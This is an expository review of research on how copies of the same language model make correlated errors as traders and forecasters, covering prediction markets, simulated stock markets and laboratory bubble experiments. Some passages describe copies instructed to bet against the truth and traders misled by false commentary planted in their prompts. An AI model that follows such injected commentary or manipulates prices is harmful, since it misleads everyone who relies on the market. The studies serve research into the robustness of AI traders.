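
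One copy answering alone was right on 70.2% of the questions. Ten independent forecasters with that accuracy would reach about 90% by majority vote. The ten-copy market reached 67.6%, with a margin of error of 5.2 points. Begin and colleagues conclude that it failed to match a single copy, but their other runs with ten honest copies reached 68.0% and 70.4%, so it is safer to conclude that the market made no difference. More traders didn't help either. Accuracy was 67.6% with five, 66.0% with 20 and 69.6% with 40. Two copies' errors had a correlation of 0.70, the value used in the earlier calculation of N_eff.

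The copies could have followed one another by watching the price, but this explains little of the correlation, because separate copies of the same model with no market between them still had an error correlation of 0.59.

### Why copies that never meet make the same mistakes

Copies err together because some questions are harder than others for their model. Let p be the probability that a copy gets a particular question wrong. It varies from question to question but is the same for every copy. On any one question, two copies' errors are independent, so both are wrong with probability p². Averaged over all questions, this is E[p²]. If the errors were unrelated across the whole test, it would be p̄², where p̄ is the average of p. The difference between the two is the variance of p. A single copy's error, counted as 1 or 0, has variance p̄(1−p̄), so the correlation is

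ρ = Var(p) / (p̄(1−p̄)).

Liu (2026), in *Two Calls, Two Moments, and the Vote-Accuracy Curve of Repeated LLM Inference*, proves the same formula for the probability of success.

Suppose a model has an error rate of 0.9 on the hard half of the questions and 0.1 on the easy half. Then p̄ is 0.5, Var(p) is 0.16, and ρ is 0.16/0.25 = 0.64. One copy is right half the time. A majority of nine copies is right on 99.9% of the easy questions and 0.1% of the hard ones, so it is also right half the time. Voting removes nearly all the wrong answers on easy questions and nearly all the correct answers on hard ones, so overall accuracy doesn't change.

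With three easy questions for every hard one, ρ would be 0.57. A single copy would be right 70% of the time, and a vote among many copies would be right 75% of the time. The accuracy of a large vote depends on how many questions lie on each side of p = 0.5, which ρ alone doesn't reveal. By Liu's formulas, if copies are right 70.2% of the time and have an error correlation of 0.59, like Llama's, a vote among an unlimited number of them could be right on between 53% and 87% of questions. N_eff is a poor guide to the benefit of voting for the same reason.

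Experiments cover much of that range:

- *Aviary* (2024) reports that voting added about 20 percentage points for AI agents that answered scientific questions with the help of tools. The researchers first discarded attempts that had failed or ended in uncertainty.
- On a test of legal documents, *Same Scores, Different Decisions* (2026) found that a vote among three identical calls changed the accuracy of four recent models by between −0.40 and +0.41 points.
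- *When Self-Consistency Backfires* (2026) tested two small models on 198 hard science problems. Voting slightly raised their average accuracy, from 34% to 37% and from 27% to 31%, but lowered it on 57% and 66% of the individual problems.

*Are More LM Calls All You Need?* (Chen, Davis and colleagues, 2024) found that adding votes from GPT-3.5 can improve accuracy at first and then reduce it. This can happen if the model almost always answers easy questions correctly but gets hard ones wrong slightly more than half the time. A few votes are then enough to settle the easy questions, and further votes mostly make wrong answers to the hard ones more likely.

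As Begin and colleagues acknowledge, TruthfulQA probably makes Llama's correlation look higher than it would on other questions, because it concentrates on falsehoods that people often repeat and that therefore appear in training data. Their questions also had settled answers and only two options, and no copy had private information. So the market tested whether trading can cancel errors, but not whether it can combine information. Copies did combine information well in the easier versions of Galanis's experiment.

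### What preference training does to a crowd

Begin and colleagues attribute much of the correlation to a stage of training called preference optimisation. After training a model on examples of good answers, many developers show it pairs of answers and train it to give more probability to the one that a person or another AI system preferred. Some developers publish their models' weights from before and after this stage, which allowed the researchers to isolate its effect. Tulu 3, from the research institute AllenAI, gave the clearest results.

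| Model | Error correlation, before → after | Accuracy of one copy, before → after | Two copies both wrong, before → after |
|---|---|---|---|
| Tulu 3, 8 billion weights | 0.56 → 0.80 | 64.4% → 66.7% | 25% → 29% |
| Tulu 3, 70 billion weights | 0.47 → 0.75 | 67.9% → 78.1% | 20% → 18% |
| Llama 3 8B, trained at Princeton | 0.18 → 0.64 | 54.3% → 58.8% | 25% → 32% |

The Princeton model was barely better than guessing before preference training, and guessing alone produces a low error correlation. Begin and colleagues therefore rely mainly on Tulu.

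They attribute the increase to preference training concentrating a model's answers on the one it has learned to favour. In the formula, this moves p towards 0 on some questions and towards 1 on others. That makes copies more alike, but it makes the price worse only if p moves towards 1 on too many questions.

The last column of the table helps to tell these cases apart. It gives the chance that two copies are both wrong, which is calculated from the other two columns as p̄² + ρp̄(1−p̄). If the price of an answer equals the share of copies that favour it, this chance is also the expected squared error of the price in a very large market. A price that stayed at 50 cents would score 25%. By this measure, preference training made a crowd of small Tulu copies less accurate and a crowd of the 70-billion-weight copies slightly more accurate, although the correlation rose by similar amounts at both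 sizes. Begin and colleagues tested no larger models, so their results support the claim that preference training makes copies more alike, but not a general claim that it makes their prices less accurate.

### Giving copies different roles

Giving copies different instructions can make them differ. When the ten Llama copies played roles such as sceptic, Bayesian and domain expert, their error correlation fell from 0.60 to 0.44. Accuracy rose from 70.4% to 73.2%, but the margins of error were over five points. Running the copies at temperatures from 0.2 to 1.8 lowered the correlation about as much but reduced accuracy by 4.4 points.

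Quantpedia's *Do LLM “Crowds” Produce Investment Signals?* describes a larger test of roles by Steven Edwards. Edwards wrote 100 investor personas for GPT-4o, including value investors, momentum traders and contrarians, and asked each to pick fifty American shares. Together they picked 1,059 different shares. The fifty most popular became the crowd's portfolio, and 46 of them were also in the list GPT-4o gave in response to a single neutral prompt. Samples of 25 personas reproduced about 88% of the portfolio.

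These results are compatible. A role can push one copy's answer away from the model's usual one, which lowers the correlation between copies, but combining the answers largely cancels these departures and restores the usual answer. Edwards's method made this likely, because counting mentions favours companies so famous that every kind of investor names them. The personas also worked from memory, with no company data to disagree about. Copies that played the same roles while reading different documents might differ more.

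The crowd's portfolio, weighted by company size, still returned 29.5% a year from January 2024, compared with 15.3% for a fund that tracks the S&P 500. Edwards attributes this mostly to a good period for large technology companies, which made up much of the portfolio.

Using different models lowered the correlation between traders' errors more than assigning roles did. Begin and colleagues compared four small models from different developers and found an average error correlation of 0.68 between two copies of the same model and 0.40 between two different models. At a correlation of 0.40, ten traders are equivalent to 2.2 independent forecasters. The researchers don't report how accurate a market of mixed models was.

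### Traders who bet against the truth

In other markets, some copies had instructions to identify the true answer and bet against it. Accuracy fell to 59.2% when five of the ten traders were adversaries, but was no lower with nine (59.6%). The adversaries evidently did not just reverse the honest copies' answers, since the correlation between the two groups' errors was only −0.33. Traders who lost money also had less to bet on later questions.

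Begin and colleagues also had copies debate, with each reading the others' arguments before giving a final answer. With one adversary, debate was 74.0% accurate and the market 67.6%. With nine adversaries, debate's accuracy fell to 44.0%, well below the market's. Copies can argue for free in a debate, but they have to pay to move a price in the market.

With eight adversaries in the market, accuracy was 55.2% when they had to bet every time and 77.2% when software cancelled their bets whenever the correct answer cost more than 65 cents. Begin and colleagues call this self-deterrence, because betting against a confident market is expensive. But the software made the choice for the adversaries, and it removed opposition only when the market was already right. A manipulator with a reason to move the price might well keep paying. The researchers treat the improvement as an upper bound, because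 the copies' overconfidence led them to bet so heavily.

### Different models, similar mistakes

Larger studies confirm that different models' errors are only partly independent. In *Correlated Errors in Large Language Models*, Kim, Garg and colleagues (2025) measured how often two models chose the same wrong answer when both were wrong. Among 71 models on a four-option test, this happened 60% of the time, compared with 33% if they had picked wrong answers at random. Among 349 models on a harder test, where most questions had ten options, the figures were 42% and 13%. Models made more similar errors if they came from the same company or had the same architecture, and so did accurate models that shared neither.

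Goel, Strüber and colleagues (2025), in *Great Models Think Alike and this Undermines AI Oversight*, found the same trend among 130 models. They measured how far two models agree beyond what their accuracies imply, as a share of the most they could:

κ = (observed agreement − expected agreement) / (1 − expected agreement).

This excess rose with accuracy, and it rose faster in models trained to follow instructions than in other models. Goel and colleagues suspect this is because developers use similar instruction data. Their result fits the finding that later stages of training increase correlation, although preference training is only one of those stages.

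Forecasting is closer to market trading than answering exam questions is. Spiro (2026), in *The Oracle's Fingerprint*, asked GPT-4o, Claude Sonnet and Gemini 1.5 Pro for the probabilities of 568 events from Metaculus, a forecasting website. The correlations between their errors were 0.74, 0.75 and 0.82, so the three models together were worth about 1.2 independent forecasters. Spiro puts typical correlations between human forecasters at 0.1 to 0.3.

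That comparison probably exaggerates the difference. Spiro defines an error as the forecast minus the outcome, with the outcome counted as 1 or 0. If two people both give a fair coin a 50% chance of heads, their errors are identical on every toss and have a correlation of 1, though neither has made a mistake. Some of the 0.74 to 0.82 therefore comes from the unpredictability of events. That part can't be subtracted using the human figure, which comes from earlier research and not from the same 568 questions.

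The models shared some avoidable error. All three overestimated the chance of a yes, by 7 to 14 percentage points on average. The Metaculus crowd's average squared error was about half the best model's. Some of the crowd's advantage may have come from following the news while the questions were open, since the models received only a title and a description. But some of the models may have seen the outcomes in training, which would have helped them.

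Shared evidence can produce shared errors too. In *Design and Evaluation of Multi-Agent AI Oracle Systems for Prediction Market Resolution* (2026), GPT-4o, DeepSeek and Llama judged how prediction-market questions had turned out, and their errors correlated at 0.53 to 0.69. When they failed together, the evidence they had retrieved was typically ambiguous, incomplete or misleading.

### How much agreement to expect

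Any measure of excess agreement depends on a baseline. In *The Subjectivity of Monoculture*, Jo, Garg and Raghavan (2026) object that the baselines used by Kim and colleagues and by Goel and colleagues ignore the difficulty of individual questions. Garg also co-wrote the Kim study. When Jo and colleagues added difficulty to the baseline, the excess correlation in the four-option data shrank sharply and became slightly negative for some pairs of models.

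The example with equal numbers of easy and hard questions shows how this can happen. Two copies that are each right half the time would agree on 50% of questions if their errors were unrelated. They actually agree on 0.9² + 0.1² = 82%, so κ is 0.32/0.5 = 0.64, the same as ρ. If the baseline allows for difficulty, the expected agreement is also 82%, which leaves no excess. The market's accuracy is 50% under either baseline, so whether the shared error is classed as "monoculture" or "difficulty" makes no difference to someone who relies on the price.

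The distinction does matter to someone deciding whether to add other models. In the version with three easy questions for every hard one, a large crowd of copies is right 75% of the time. A market with equal numbers of that model and two others is still right 75% of the time if all three find exactly the same questions hard, but 84% of the time if each model's hard questions are unrelated to the others'.

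Answers from one model cannot show which of these is the case, because a question that is hard for that model looks the same as one that is hard for everybody. When Jo and colleagues analysed only OpenAI's models, question difficulty seemed to account for almost all the agreement. The correlation among those models reappeared when the researchers added other companies' models. They also prove that a flexible enough baseline can account for any pattern of agreement, so finding no excess agreement is not by itself evidence of independence.

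In the larger collection of mostly open models, some excess agreement remained. The models clustered more by developer and family than by strength in particular subjects, and Jo and colleagues conclude that some monoculture there is real. Goel and colleagues had used a different check for difficulty and found that similarity stayed roughly constant from easy questions to hard ones. That supports their claim that better models make more similar errors, but it doesn't show how much of the agreement at any given level of ability is excessive.

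### When every owner picks the better model

Owners may all choose the same model even when a mix of models would make the price more accurate. Jon Kleinberg and Manish Raghavan made the general argument in *Algorithmic Monoculture and Social Welfare* (2021), using the example of firms that rank job applicants. Each firm may gain by adopting a shared algorithm that is more accurate than its own judgement. But the firms then make the same mistakes, and together they can end up with worse hires than if each had kept its own method.

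The same thing can happen to a price. In the mixed market with 84% accuracy, each trader's model is right 70% of the time. Suppose a new model appears for which only a fifth of the questions are hard, and a single copy is right 74% of the time. Owners who want the best adviser will switch to it. Once everybody has switched, each owner has better advice, but the market's accuracy has fallen to 80%. The higher profit from using a different model gives owners some reason not to switch, but only if they know that the others share an error, and they would not learn that by comparing accuracy scores.

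A developer could try to restore variety by training several versions of a model on the same data, each with different random choices. Cohen, Kleinberg and Reingold (2026) show in *Monoculture Robust Learning* that this works when failures come from those random choices. But when the data lacks the relevant cases, such as a rare kind of mine failure, every version is likely to miss them.

The loss from convergence need not be large. *Price of Anarchy of Algorithmic Monoculture* (2026) calculates the worst possible welfare loss in one kind of hiring market and concludes that monoculture poses no grave risk there. Prediction markets differ because everyone who uses a price depends on the same number being right, while a firm in that hiring market needs only a good applicant.

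## A simulated stock market in which every trader reads the same false commentary

Ross and colleagues simulated a stock market to find out whether better models lead to better prices, and concluded that they can lead to worse ones. Traders in this market have to keep moving the price towards a share value that changes, whereas the Llama copies bet on questions with fixed answers.

### Two parts of an order

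Ross and colleagues split each trader's order into a part that corrects mispricing and a remainder:

order = λ × (fundamental value − price) + remainder.

λ is the number of shares the trader typically buys per dollar of underpricing, estimated by regression from its orders. Suppose a share is worth $120 and costs $100, and a trader with λ = 1.2 buys 30 shares. The corrective part is 1.2 × 20 = 24 shares. The other 6 might come from a rising price, a comment the trader has read or spare cash. This remainder is unrelated to the gap between price and value, so it doesn't reliably close it, but it isn't necessarily foolish, since the trader may be responding to something that is usually informative.

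If a hundred traders have unrelated remainders of typically 6 shares, their average remainder is typically 0.6 shares, and the price ends up about 50 cents from the stock's value. If all hundred have the same remainder of 6, they keep buying after the price reaches that value, $120. The price stops at $125, where each trader's corrective part is a sale of 6 shares, which cancels the remainder. Adding traders would shrink the 50-cent error but not the $5 error, for the same reason that it cannot lower the floor ρσ².

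### Capability and similar orders

To measure how similar the remainders are, Ross and colleagues gave seven models 64 descriptions of a market that varied in mispricing, recent trend, volatility and analysts' views. Each model answered each description five times. The researchers averaged the five answers, subtracted the corrective part and correlated the remainders for each of the 21 pairs of models.

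Pairs of more capable models had more similar remainders. General capability was measured either by MMLU-Pro, a test of knowledge and reasoning, or by a rating based on people's votes between chatbots' answers. A regression on a pair's average capability, controlling for whether the two models shared a provider, explained 58% of the variation in the correlation between their remainders when it used the test scores and 48% when it used the ratings. Sharing a provider made no significant difference. Across the panel, the remainders had a correlation of about 0.48, so even a large number of such models would count for only about two independent ones.

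The 21 pairs are weaker evidence than they seem, because each model appears in six of them. Tieman and Markou (2026), in *Inferred Generative-Process Diversity Predicts Correlated Failure Across Language Models*, point out that pairs that share a model are not independent, and they calculate their margins of error by resampling models instead of pairs. The finding about providers is weaker still. Ross and colleagues list eight models, two from each of four companies, so any seven include only three same-provider pairs. In Kim and colleagues' much larger samples, two models from the same company chose the same wrong answer more often, by 6.6 percentage points among 349 models and by 2.2 points among 71, after allowing for accuracy.

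The link between capability and correlated errors has better support. Hossain, Yousefi and Lim (2026), in *Agreement Overstates Evidence*, had models judge which of two answers was better. Three leading models from different companies (GPT-5.6 Sol, Claude Opus 5 and Grok 4.5) were right 92% of the time on average, and their errors had a correlation of 0.56. Five small open models were right 66% of the time, with a correlation of 0.20. On a second set of questions, about safety, the leading models were only slightly more accurate than the small ones, yet their errors were still about twice as correlated. Leading models may therefore share something besides accuracy that makes their errors alike.

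Ross and colleagues suggest two possible causes: overlapping training data and training towards answers people prefer. Begin and colleagues found that preference training makes copies of one model more alike, but it may not make different models converge. When Hossain and colleagues fine-tuned three small models with a reinforcement learning method, the correlation between the judges' errors fell from 0.17 to 0.15.

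Two models' remainders can also be correlated without the models sharing a mistake. The regression removed only the response to mispricing, so two models that both give some weight to analysts will have correlated remainders even if the analysts are worth listening to. If weaker models answer more erratically, the randomness lowers their measured correlation, although averaging five answers reduces this effect.

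Even a real increase in correlation may not make prices worse, because the floor also depends on the size of the remainders. If better models raised the correlation from 0.3 to 0.6 but cut the variance of each remainder from 0.03 to 0.01, the floor would fall from 0.009 to 0.006. Ross and colleagues acknowledge that the two effects compete, but they report one floor for the whole panel and do not compare weaker models with stronger ones.

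0.48 is probably too low for a single-model market, because the panel compared different models and never two copies of the same one.

### Accurate signals and larger orders

In the simulated market, traders exchanged one share for 100 rounds. Its value started at $100, rose to $120 after a third of the rounds and fell to $90 after two thirds. The AI traders in each run were copies of one model, and the rest were noise traders. Each AI trader saw the current price, recent prices, its own cash and shares, and a noisy signal of the share's value. After every round the price changed by

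δ × (shares bought − shares sold) / N,

where N is the number of traders and δ sets how strongly orders move the price.

With all three models, the price stayed closer to value as AI traders replaced noise traders. This improvement was easy to achieve, since the AI traders received a signal of value and the noise traders ordered at random. A simple program that bought when the price was below the signal and sold when it was above would also have helped. Still, the AI traders brought the price closer to value even though all of them in a given run were copies of the same model.

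The models differed in how much they improved it. The table gives their results in markets with no noise traders and in the later experiment with false comments.

| Model | MMLU-Pro score | λ (shares per dollar of mispricing) | Average distance of price from value | Orders in the right direction, false comments |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 2.0 Flash Lite | 72.4% | 1.51 | $1.33 | 68% (Gemini 2.0 Flash) |
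| Claude Haiku 4.5 | 80.0% | 1.25 | $1.69 | 54% |
| Claude Sonnet 4.6 | 88.0% | 1.15 | $2.10 | 42% |

The most capable model's market had the least accurate price. Similarity between traders does not explain this, because every market consisted of copies of a single model. Ross and colleagues attribute it to the size of the orders. In the example of the $125 share, the price settled where the error equalled the remainder divided by λ. Multiplying the errors in the table by λ gives 2.0, 2.1 and 2.4 shares, so on this rough calculation the three models had similar remainders, and Gemini did best mainly because it corrected mispricing more forcefully. Three models are too few to establish the rule.

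Larger orders help close the gap between value and price only while the market can absorb them. If every trader has the same λ and no remainder, each round multiplies the gap by 1 − δλ. At δ = 0.1, ten rounds shrink a $20 gap to $3.89 with Gemini's λ and to $5.89 with Sonnet's. In a much thinner market, with δ = 1.5, the price would overshoot the value with either λ. The swings would shrink by about a quarter each round with Sonnet's λ, but grow by about a quarter with Gemini's until the traders ran out of cash or shares.

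Prices also became more volatile as the AI share grew. Some of that volatility is desirable, because a price that tracks $20 and $30 jumps in value has to move more than one that doesn't.

### Eight comments against one signal

Ross and colleagues then added commentary to the same market. Every AI trader read eight comments in every round. In the neutral version, these were routine remarks that pointed in different directions, such as a remark that the company had beaten its earnings forecast. In the false version, traders read in all eight comments that the signal of value was 25 to 30% too high and that they should use a lower figure. The researchers raised the share of AI traders from zero to 100% in steps of 20 points and ran each combination three times.

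When the comments were neutral, every order from all three models moved the price towards the share's value, but many orders moved it away when the comments were false. For example, if a share worth $120 is priced at $100, a trader who believes the false comments thinks it is worth $84 to $90, and sells. The price became less accurate as the proportion of AI traders grew. With only AI traders, who had a good signal but also a reason to distrust it, the average error was five to seven times as large as with only noise traders, who knew nothing about the share's value.

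Haiku could score 54%, which is close to chance, without guessing. Once the copies have pushed the price down to what they think the share is worth, they will sometimes buy and sometimes sell. Every purchase then counts as a move in the right direction, because the price is below the true value.

However, belief in the comments may not explain the whole error. A price that stayed at $100 would be wrong by about $10 on average. A price that was always 25 to 30% below value would be wrong by $26 to $31, or about three times as much. The error was five to seven times the baseline, so either the copies sold until the price was well below even the false estimate, or the market of noise traders tracked value better than a fixed price would.

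The traders also had no way to find out that the comments were wrong. They did not learn from one round to the next, and their prompts didn't show how earlier commentary had turned out. In a real market, earnings reports would eventually contradict a false story, and some owners would stop using the source. Ross and colleagues did not give the same comments to human traders, so the experiment can't show whether people would have done better. And because the researchers put the comments into the prompts themselves, it doesn't show how hard it would be to plant such a story and profit from it.

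*Fin-Bias* (Hu and Zhao, 2026) ran a milder test and found weaker effects. It replaced the rating in the opening sentence of 8,868 analysts' reports on companies with a different one. GPT-5 gave the fake rating 34% of the time and Claude 4 Sonnet 36%. Some of these matches were probably coincidence, since GPT-5 disagreed with the analyst in about 13% of cases when the report contained no rating. Across all the models, the share of answers matching the fake rating ranged from 11% to 60% and was not strongly related to model size. Sonnet's poor result with the eight comments is therefore not good evidence that more capable models are generally easier to mislead.

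### Shared weights and shared reading

Ross and colleagues' breakdown of the remainder helps separate the effect of a common model from that of common commentary. In the earlier illustration, remainders had a correlation of 0.7 within a model family and 0.2 between families. Suppose every trader then reads the same commentary, and it adds four times the remainder's original total variance to the portion that comes from common surroundings. The correlation rises to 0.94 within a family and 0.84 between families, so mixing models, which previously removed most of the correlation, now removes very little.

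The experiment fits this account. Three models, each tested in its own market, all went wrong after reading the same comments, so a market that mixed them would very probably have gone wrong too. The weights still mattered, since Gemini resisted the comments better than Sonnet did. But no market mixed the models, and none gave copies of one model different things to read, so the results cannot show how much of the damage came from the shared comments and how much from the shared weights. *Decorrelating the Advice Layer* (Kohli, 2026) separated the two in a simulation of investment advice. False input that reached every provider did about the same damage however concentrated the market was, while the damage from false input to a single provider grew with that provider's share.

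The false comments also always pushed in the same direction. A constant push is a bias like μ, which correlation does not measure. Ross and colleagues recommend auditing how correlated deployed models' behaviour is, but such an audit could miss a story that makes every trader too pessimistic by the same amount in every round.

All the AI traders in the simulation started with the same cash and shares, so they reached their limits at similar times whichever model they ran on. This made them behave more alike, regardless of their weights or the commentary they read. Ross and colleagues consider the shared starting position the main common influence in their ordinary runs. It should matter less in real markets, where owners have different holdings.

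The simulations varied the share of AI traders but not the total number of traders. The claim that a larger population would not average out the error therefore rests on the variance formula and on averages of two to eight answers from the panel. Ross and colleagues list population size as something still to test.

### Copies that traded real money

Copies of one model have already traded in large numbers outside a simulation. *What LLM Trading Agents Actually Do in Production* (Barton, Constantakis and colleagues, 2026) describes 3,505 accounts that traded twelve memecoins (cryptocurrencies based on jokes or internet fads) for 21 days in February and March 2026. Each account held its owner's money and ran on a copy of the open model Qwen3-235B. On 1 March, 1,544 of the copies bought the same coin within one hour. The average overlap between two portfolios (the coins in both as a share of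 the coins in either) rose from 30% to 47% over the three weeks.

The copies did not always trade in the same direction. About 93% of trades took place in five-minute periods that had both buyers and sellers. Memecoins pay their holders nothing, so there is no fundamental value to compare their prices with. The record also has no comparison group of human traders or other models, so it can't show how much of the convergence came from the shared weights.

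Barton and colleagues report good evidence about shared reading. In a second group of agents, most of which traded with play money, each agent saw a list of the three assets that had gained the most. Agents chose the third-ranked asset 1.75 times as often as the fourth, which the list left out, although assets on either side of the cutoff were in similar market conditions. Barton and colleagues conclude that the list itself influenced the choice. A platform could weaken this effect without changing the model by showing different agents different assets.

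## Laboratory asset markets with one model and with several

Ross and colleagues set the value of their share from outside the market and gave every trader a signal of it. A price can also go wrong because traders are trying to predict one another. In *Machine Spirits*, Saxena, Pangallo and colleagues (2026) studied this by replacing the human participants with AI agents in an experiment that Cars Hommes and colleagues published in 2008.

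### A price made of forecasts

Each market has six agents, who advise pension funds for 50 periods. A share pays an average dividend of 3 guilders per period, and money in the bank earns 5%. The share's fundamental value is 3/0.05 = 60 guilders, because 60 guilders in the bank would also earn 3. The agents don't trade. Each forecasts the next period's price, and a formula turns the six forecasts into the current price:

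p_t = (average forecast for period t+1 + 3) / 1.05.

If the average forecast is 60, the price is 63/1.05 = 60. If the average forecast is 80, the price is 83/1.05, or about 79, so a high forecast produces a price almost as high. Economists call this positive feedback. Del Rio-Chanona, Pangallo and Hommes (2025), in *Can Generative AI agents behave like humans?*, contrast it with negative feedback, where firms that expect a high price produce more, which lowers the price. According to *Minimizing Errors or Surprises?* (2024), prices in such experiments usually settle quickly at fundamental value under negative feedback, while positive feedback tends to produce lasting bubbles and crashes.

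The agents know the dividend and the interest rate, so they could calculate the share's value, which is 60. They don't know the price formula or one another's forecasts. An agent earns up to 1,300 points per period for matching the price and nothing if it misses by 7 or more. Suppose that in every period five agents forecast 80 and the sixth forecasts 60. The price is then about 76, so the five earn about 850 points each per period and the sixth earns nothing, even though it forecast the share's true value. *Super-exponential bubbles in lab experiments* (2012) attributes the loose link between price and value in the human experiment to this reward, since predicting other people's forecasts earned more points than calculating the value.

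### Fifteen models, one at a time

Saxena and colleagues tested 15 models, each in markets of six copies. They counted a bubble whenever the price stayed above 300, five times the fundamental value, for at least three periods in a row. The table converts their measures of overpricing into prices for eight of the models and for the people in the 2008 experiment. Agents could not forecast a price above 1,000, so the highest possible market price was about 955.

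| Participants | Runs | Runs with a bubble | Average price | Average peak price |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| OLMO-Think | 17 | 100% | 425 | 954 |
| o3-mini | 6 | 100% | 430 | 913 |
| Qwen3-14B | 20 | 100% | 255 | 919 |
| o3 | 6 | 100% | 145 | 810 |
| Qwen3-32B | 15 | 40% | 187 | 428 |
| GPT-4o Mini | 6 | 0% | 76 | 95 |
| GPT-5 Mini | 6 | 0% | 61 | 61 |
| Gemini-3-Flash | 6 | 0% | 60 | 60 |
| People | 6 | 83% | 204 | 790 |

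All of the 15 models except Qwen3-32B either always formed bubbles or never did. Some models had only six runs, but the pattern holds up where there were more. Qwen3-14B formed bubbles in 56 of 58 runs across various temperature and memory settings. Knowing which model the participants are copies of therefore helps an observer predict whether the price will be right far more than knowing only that they are all copies of one model.

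The models that formed bubbles mostly had middling scores on tests of mathematics and science. They could extrapolate an accelerating trend but, unlike the strongest models, did not settle on the value of 60. Saxena and colleagues tested the role of reasoning by switching it off in Qwen3-14B. The model formed a bubble in all 20 runs with reasoning and in none of the 40 without it. With reasoning still off, adding a prompt to look for accelerating trends brought bubbles back in 52% of 40 runs. All these copies had the same weights, so a default setting or a line in a shared prompt could determine whether a single-model market is stable.

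### Dispersion and common error

Copies of one model rarely gave identical forecasts, even though their markets nearly always ended the same way. To separate the two levels, Saxena and colleagues split the average squared forecast error into two parts. For one period with H agents,

(1/H) Σ (f_h − p)² = (1/H) Σ (f_h − f̄)² + (f̄ − p)²,

where f_h is agent h's forecast, f̄ the average forecast and p the price that follows. The first part, the dispersion error, measures how much the agents differ from one another. The second, the common error, measures how far their average is from the price.

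Suppose six copies forecast prices of 440, 460, 490, 510, 540 and 560 for the next period, and the price turns out to be 400. Their average forecast is 500, so the dispersion error is about 1,767 and the common error is 10,000. The disagreement did not affect the price in the period when they made the forecasts, because the formula uses only the average. Six forecasts of exactly 500 would have produced the same price, 479.

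All the models except Gemini-3-Flash had some dispersion error. In four of the five models that formed bubbles, the common error was larger than the dispersion error. The copies extrapolated by different amounts, but enough of them extrapolated to make the price rise sharply every time.

The common error can be small even when the price is wrong, because the formula compares forecasts with the market price, not with fundamental value. If six copies forecast 80 in every period, the price stays at about 79 and the common error is less than 1, but the share is overpriced by 19 guilders.

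### Six models in one market

Saxena and colleagues also ran 50 markets in which each of the six agents used a different model. In single-model markets, Qwen3-14B and OLMO-Think had always formed bubbles. R1-Llama and Gemma had made biased forecasts but never formed a bubble, and Gemini-3-Flash and GPT-5 Mini had stayed at or near 60.

A bubble formed in 26 of the 50 runs, which differed only in their random draws. In 15 of the 26, the large price swings came in the first half, in five they continued throughout, and in six they came only after 25 fairly calm periods. In the 24 runs without a bubble, prices stayed calm in 15, usually close to 60, and fluctuated more in the other nine.

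Two bubble-forming agents out of six could not have pushed the price this high alone. If Gemini-3-Flash and GPT-5 Mini had kept forecasting 60, the price could not have risen much above 650, but in some runs it went well above that, so those two models must have changed their forecasts in response to the price.

A simplified calculation shows how such a market can go either way. Suppose each agent either forecasts 60 or follows the trend, and a trend follower expects the gap between the price and 60 to be one and a half times the last gap it saw. With k trend followers among the six, each period multiplies the gap by

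1.5k / (6 × 1.05) ≈ 0.24k.

With two trend followers the gap halves every period, with four it shrinks by about 5%, and with five it grows by 19%. One agent's decision can therefore determine whether a bubble forms. An agent that forecasts 60 earns nothing once the price is 7 or more away, so a few high early prices may lead it to switch to following the trend, which pushes the next prices higher still. If the early prices happen to stay near 60, the trend followers have little to extrapolate. In a single-model market, most copies respond to a rising price in the same way, so chance has less influence on the outcome.

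These agents forecast a price that their own forecasts create, but the calculation of N_eff assumed that traders estimate something independent of their estimates. A model that would have forecast 60 on its own may follow the others to a higher forecast. Common error still made up 41% of the squared forecast error in the mixed markets.

The mixed market was less likely to form a bubble than a market of Qwen3-14B copies and more likely than a market of Gemini-3-Flash copies. Whether mixing models improves prices in these markets therefore depends on which single model the mixture is compared with. Random sampling does not seem to be the main reason the outcomes varied, since bubbles formed in 55% of 20 runs at a temperature of 0.3 and in 41% of 17 runs at 0.7. Saxena and colleagues found no other mixture whose outcomes varied so much. Markets with five Qwen3-14B agents and one agent using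 another model formed a bubble every time.

### One outsider among five copies

In those markets, Gemini-3-Flash and GPT-5 Mini both began by forecasting 60 and stopped when that earned them too little. GPT-5 Mini moved gradually, blending the fundamental value with the trend before switching entirely to extrapolation. Gemini-3-Flash soon began to estimate what the other agents would forecast and based its own forecast on those estimates.

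| Sixth agent | Its points per period | Points per period for each of the five Qwens | Periods from start of bubble to peak | Periods from peak to half the peak price |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini-3-Flash | 535.5 | 387.9 | 6.1 | 5.9 |
| GPT-5 Mini | 320.1 | 405.8 | 9.2 | 9.2 |
| Another Qwen3-14B | not given | not given | 6.6 | 8.6 |

Gemini-3-Flash profited from its rivals' predictability, and its presence made bubbles grow and burst faster. GPT-5 Mini slowed their growth but did not prevent it. Both agents were told to maximise their earnings, and Gemini-3-Flash tried to do so by joining a bubble in a share it had always priced correctly in markets without other models.

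Gemini-3-Flash may have benefited from its training data. It sometimes referred to the pricing formula, which was not in its prompt, and it could identify the 2008 paper when asked directly. But GPT-5 Mini could also identify the paper, and it earned less than the Qwens. Familiarity with the experiment doesn't guarantee a stable price either, since o3 recognised it and formed a bubble in every run.

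### Agents that buy and sell

*LLM Trading*, an earlier study by Henning, Ojha and colleagues (2025), found much calmer single-model markets. In each market, 20 copies of one model traded a share with a constant value of 14 over 30 periods. The typical gap between price and value, measured as the square root of the average squared error, was 0.7 with Claude 3.5 Sonnet, 0.9 with GPT-4o, 4.2 with Grok-2 and 5.1 with GPT-3.5. For the average price in 19 human markets, it was 20.7. Some errors were underpricing rather than bubbles, as when copies of Gemini 1.5 Pro traded the share well below its value for a time.

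Their design made the share easier to price correctly. Their prompt told the agents that each share would turn into 14 units of cash at the end and warned them about paying more than that as the end approached. Saxena and colleagues' agents had to calculate for themselves that a share was worth 60, and nobody promised to buy the shares back.

The agents could also profit from knowing that a share was too expensive. If the price was 20, an agent could sell the share, earn 1.00 in interest per period instead of an average dividend of 0.70, and avoid being left with a share worth 14. In the forecasting experiment, an agent with the same knowledge loses points whenever it is the only one acting on it.

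These differences don't fully explain the calm, because the choice of model also matters under the trading design. In *Dissecting AI Trading*, Ouyang and Sui (2026) ran a 20-period version with 14 models. For a share worth 14, the typical error was 0.03 with DeepSeek V3, 10.7 with Llama 3.1 70B, and only 0.2 with the newer Llama 3.3 70B. A model's results in one design also don't reliably carry over to the other. GPT-4o Mini was typically off by 10.3 in Ouyang and Sui's markets, or 74% of the share's value, yet in Saxena and colleagues' markets it overpriced the share by only 26% on average and never formed a bubble.

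Mixed markets were less predictable in the trading design as well. Henning and colleagues ran three markets with four agents from each of six models. Prices stayed close to 14 in two of them, and the third had a clear bubble, though smaller than people typically produce. When Ouyang and Sui paired models in equal numbers, some pairs had results between those of the two models alone, while others did about as badly as the worse model.

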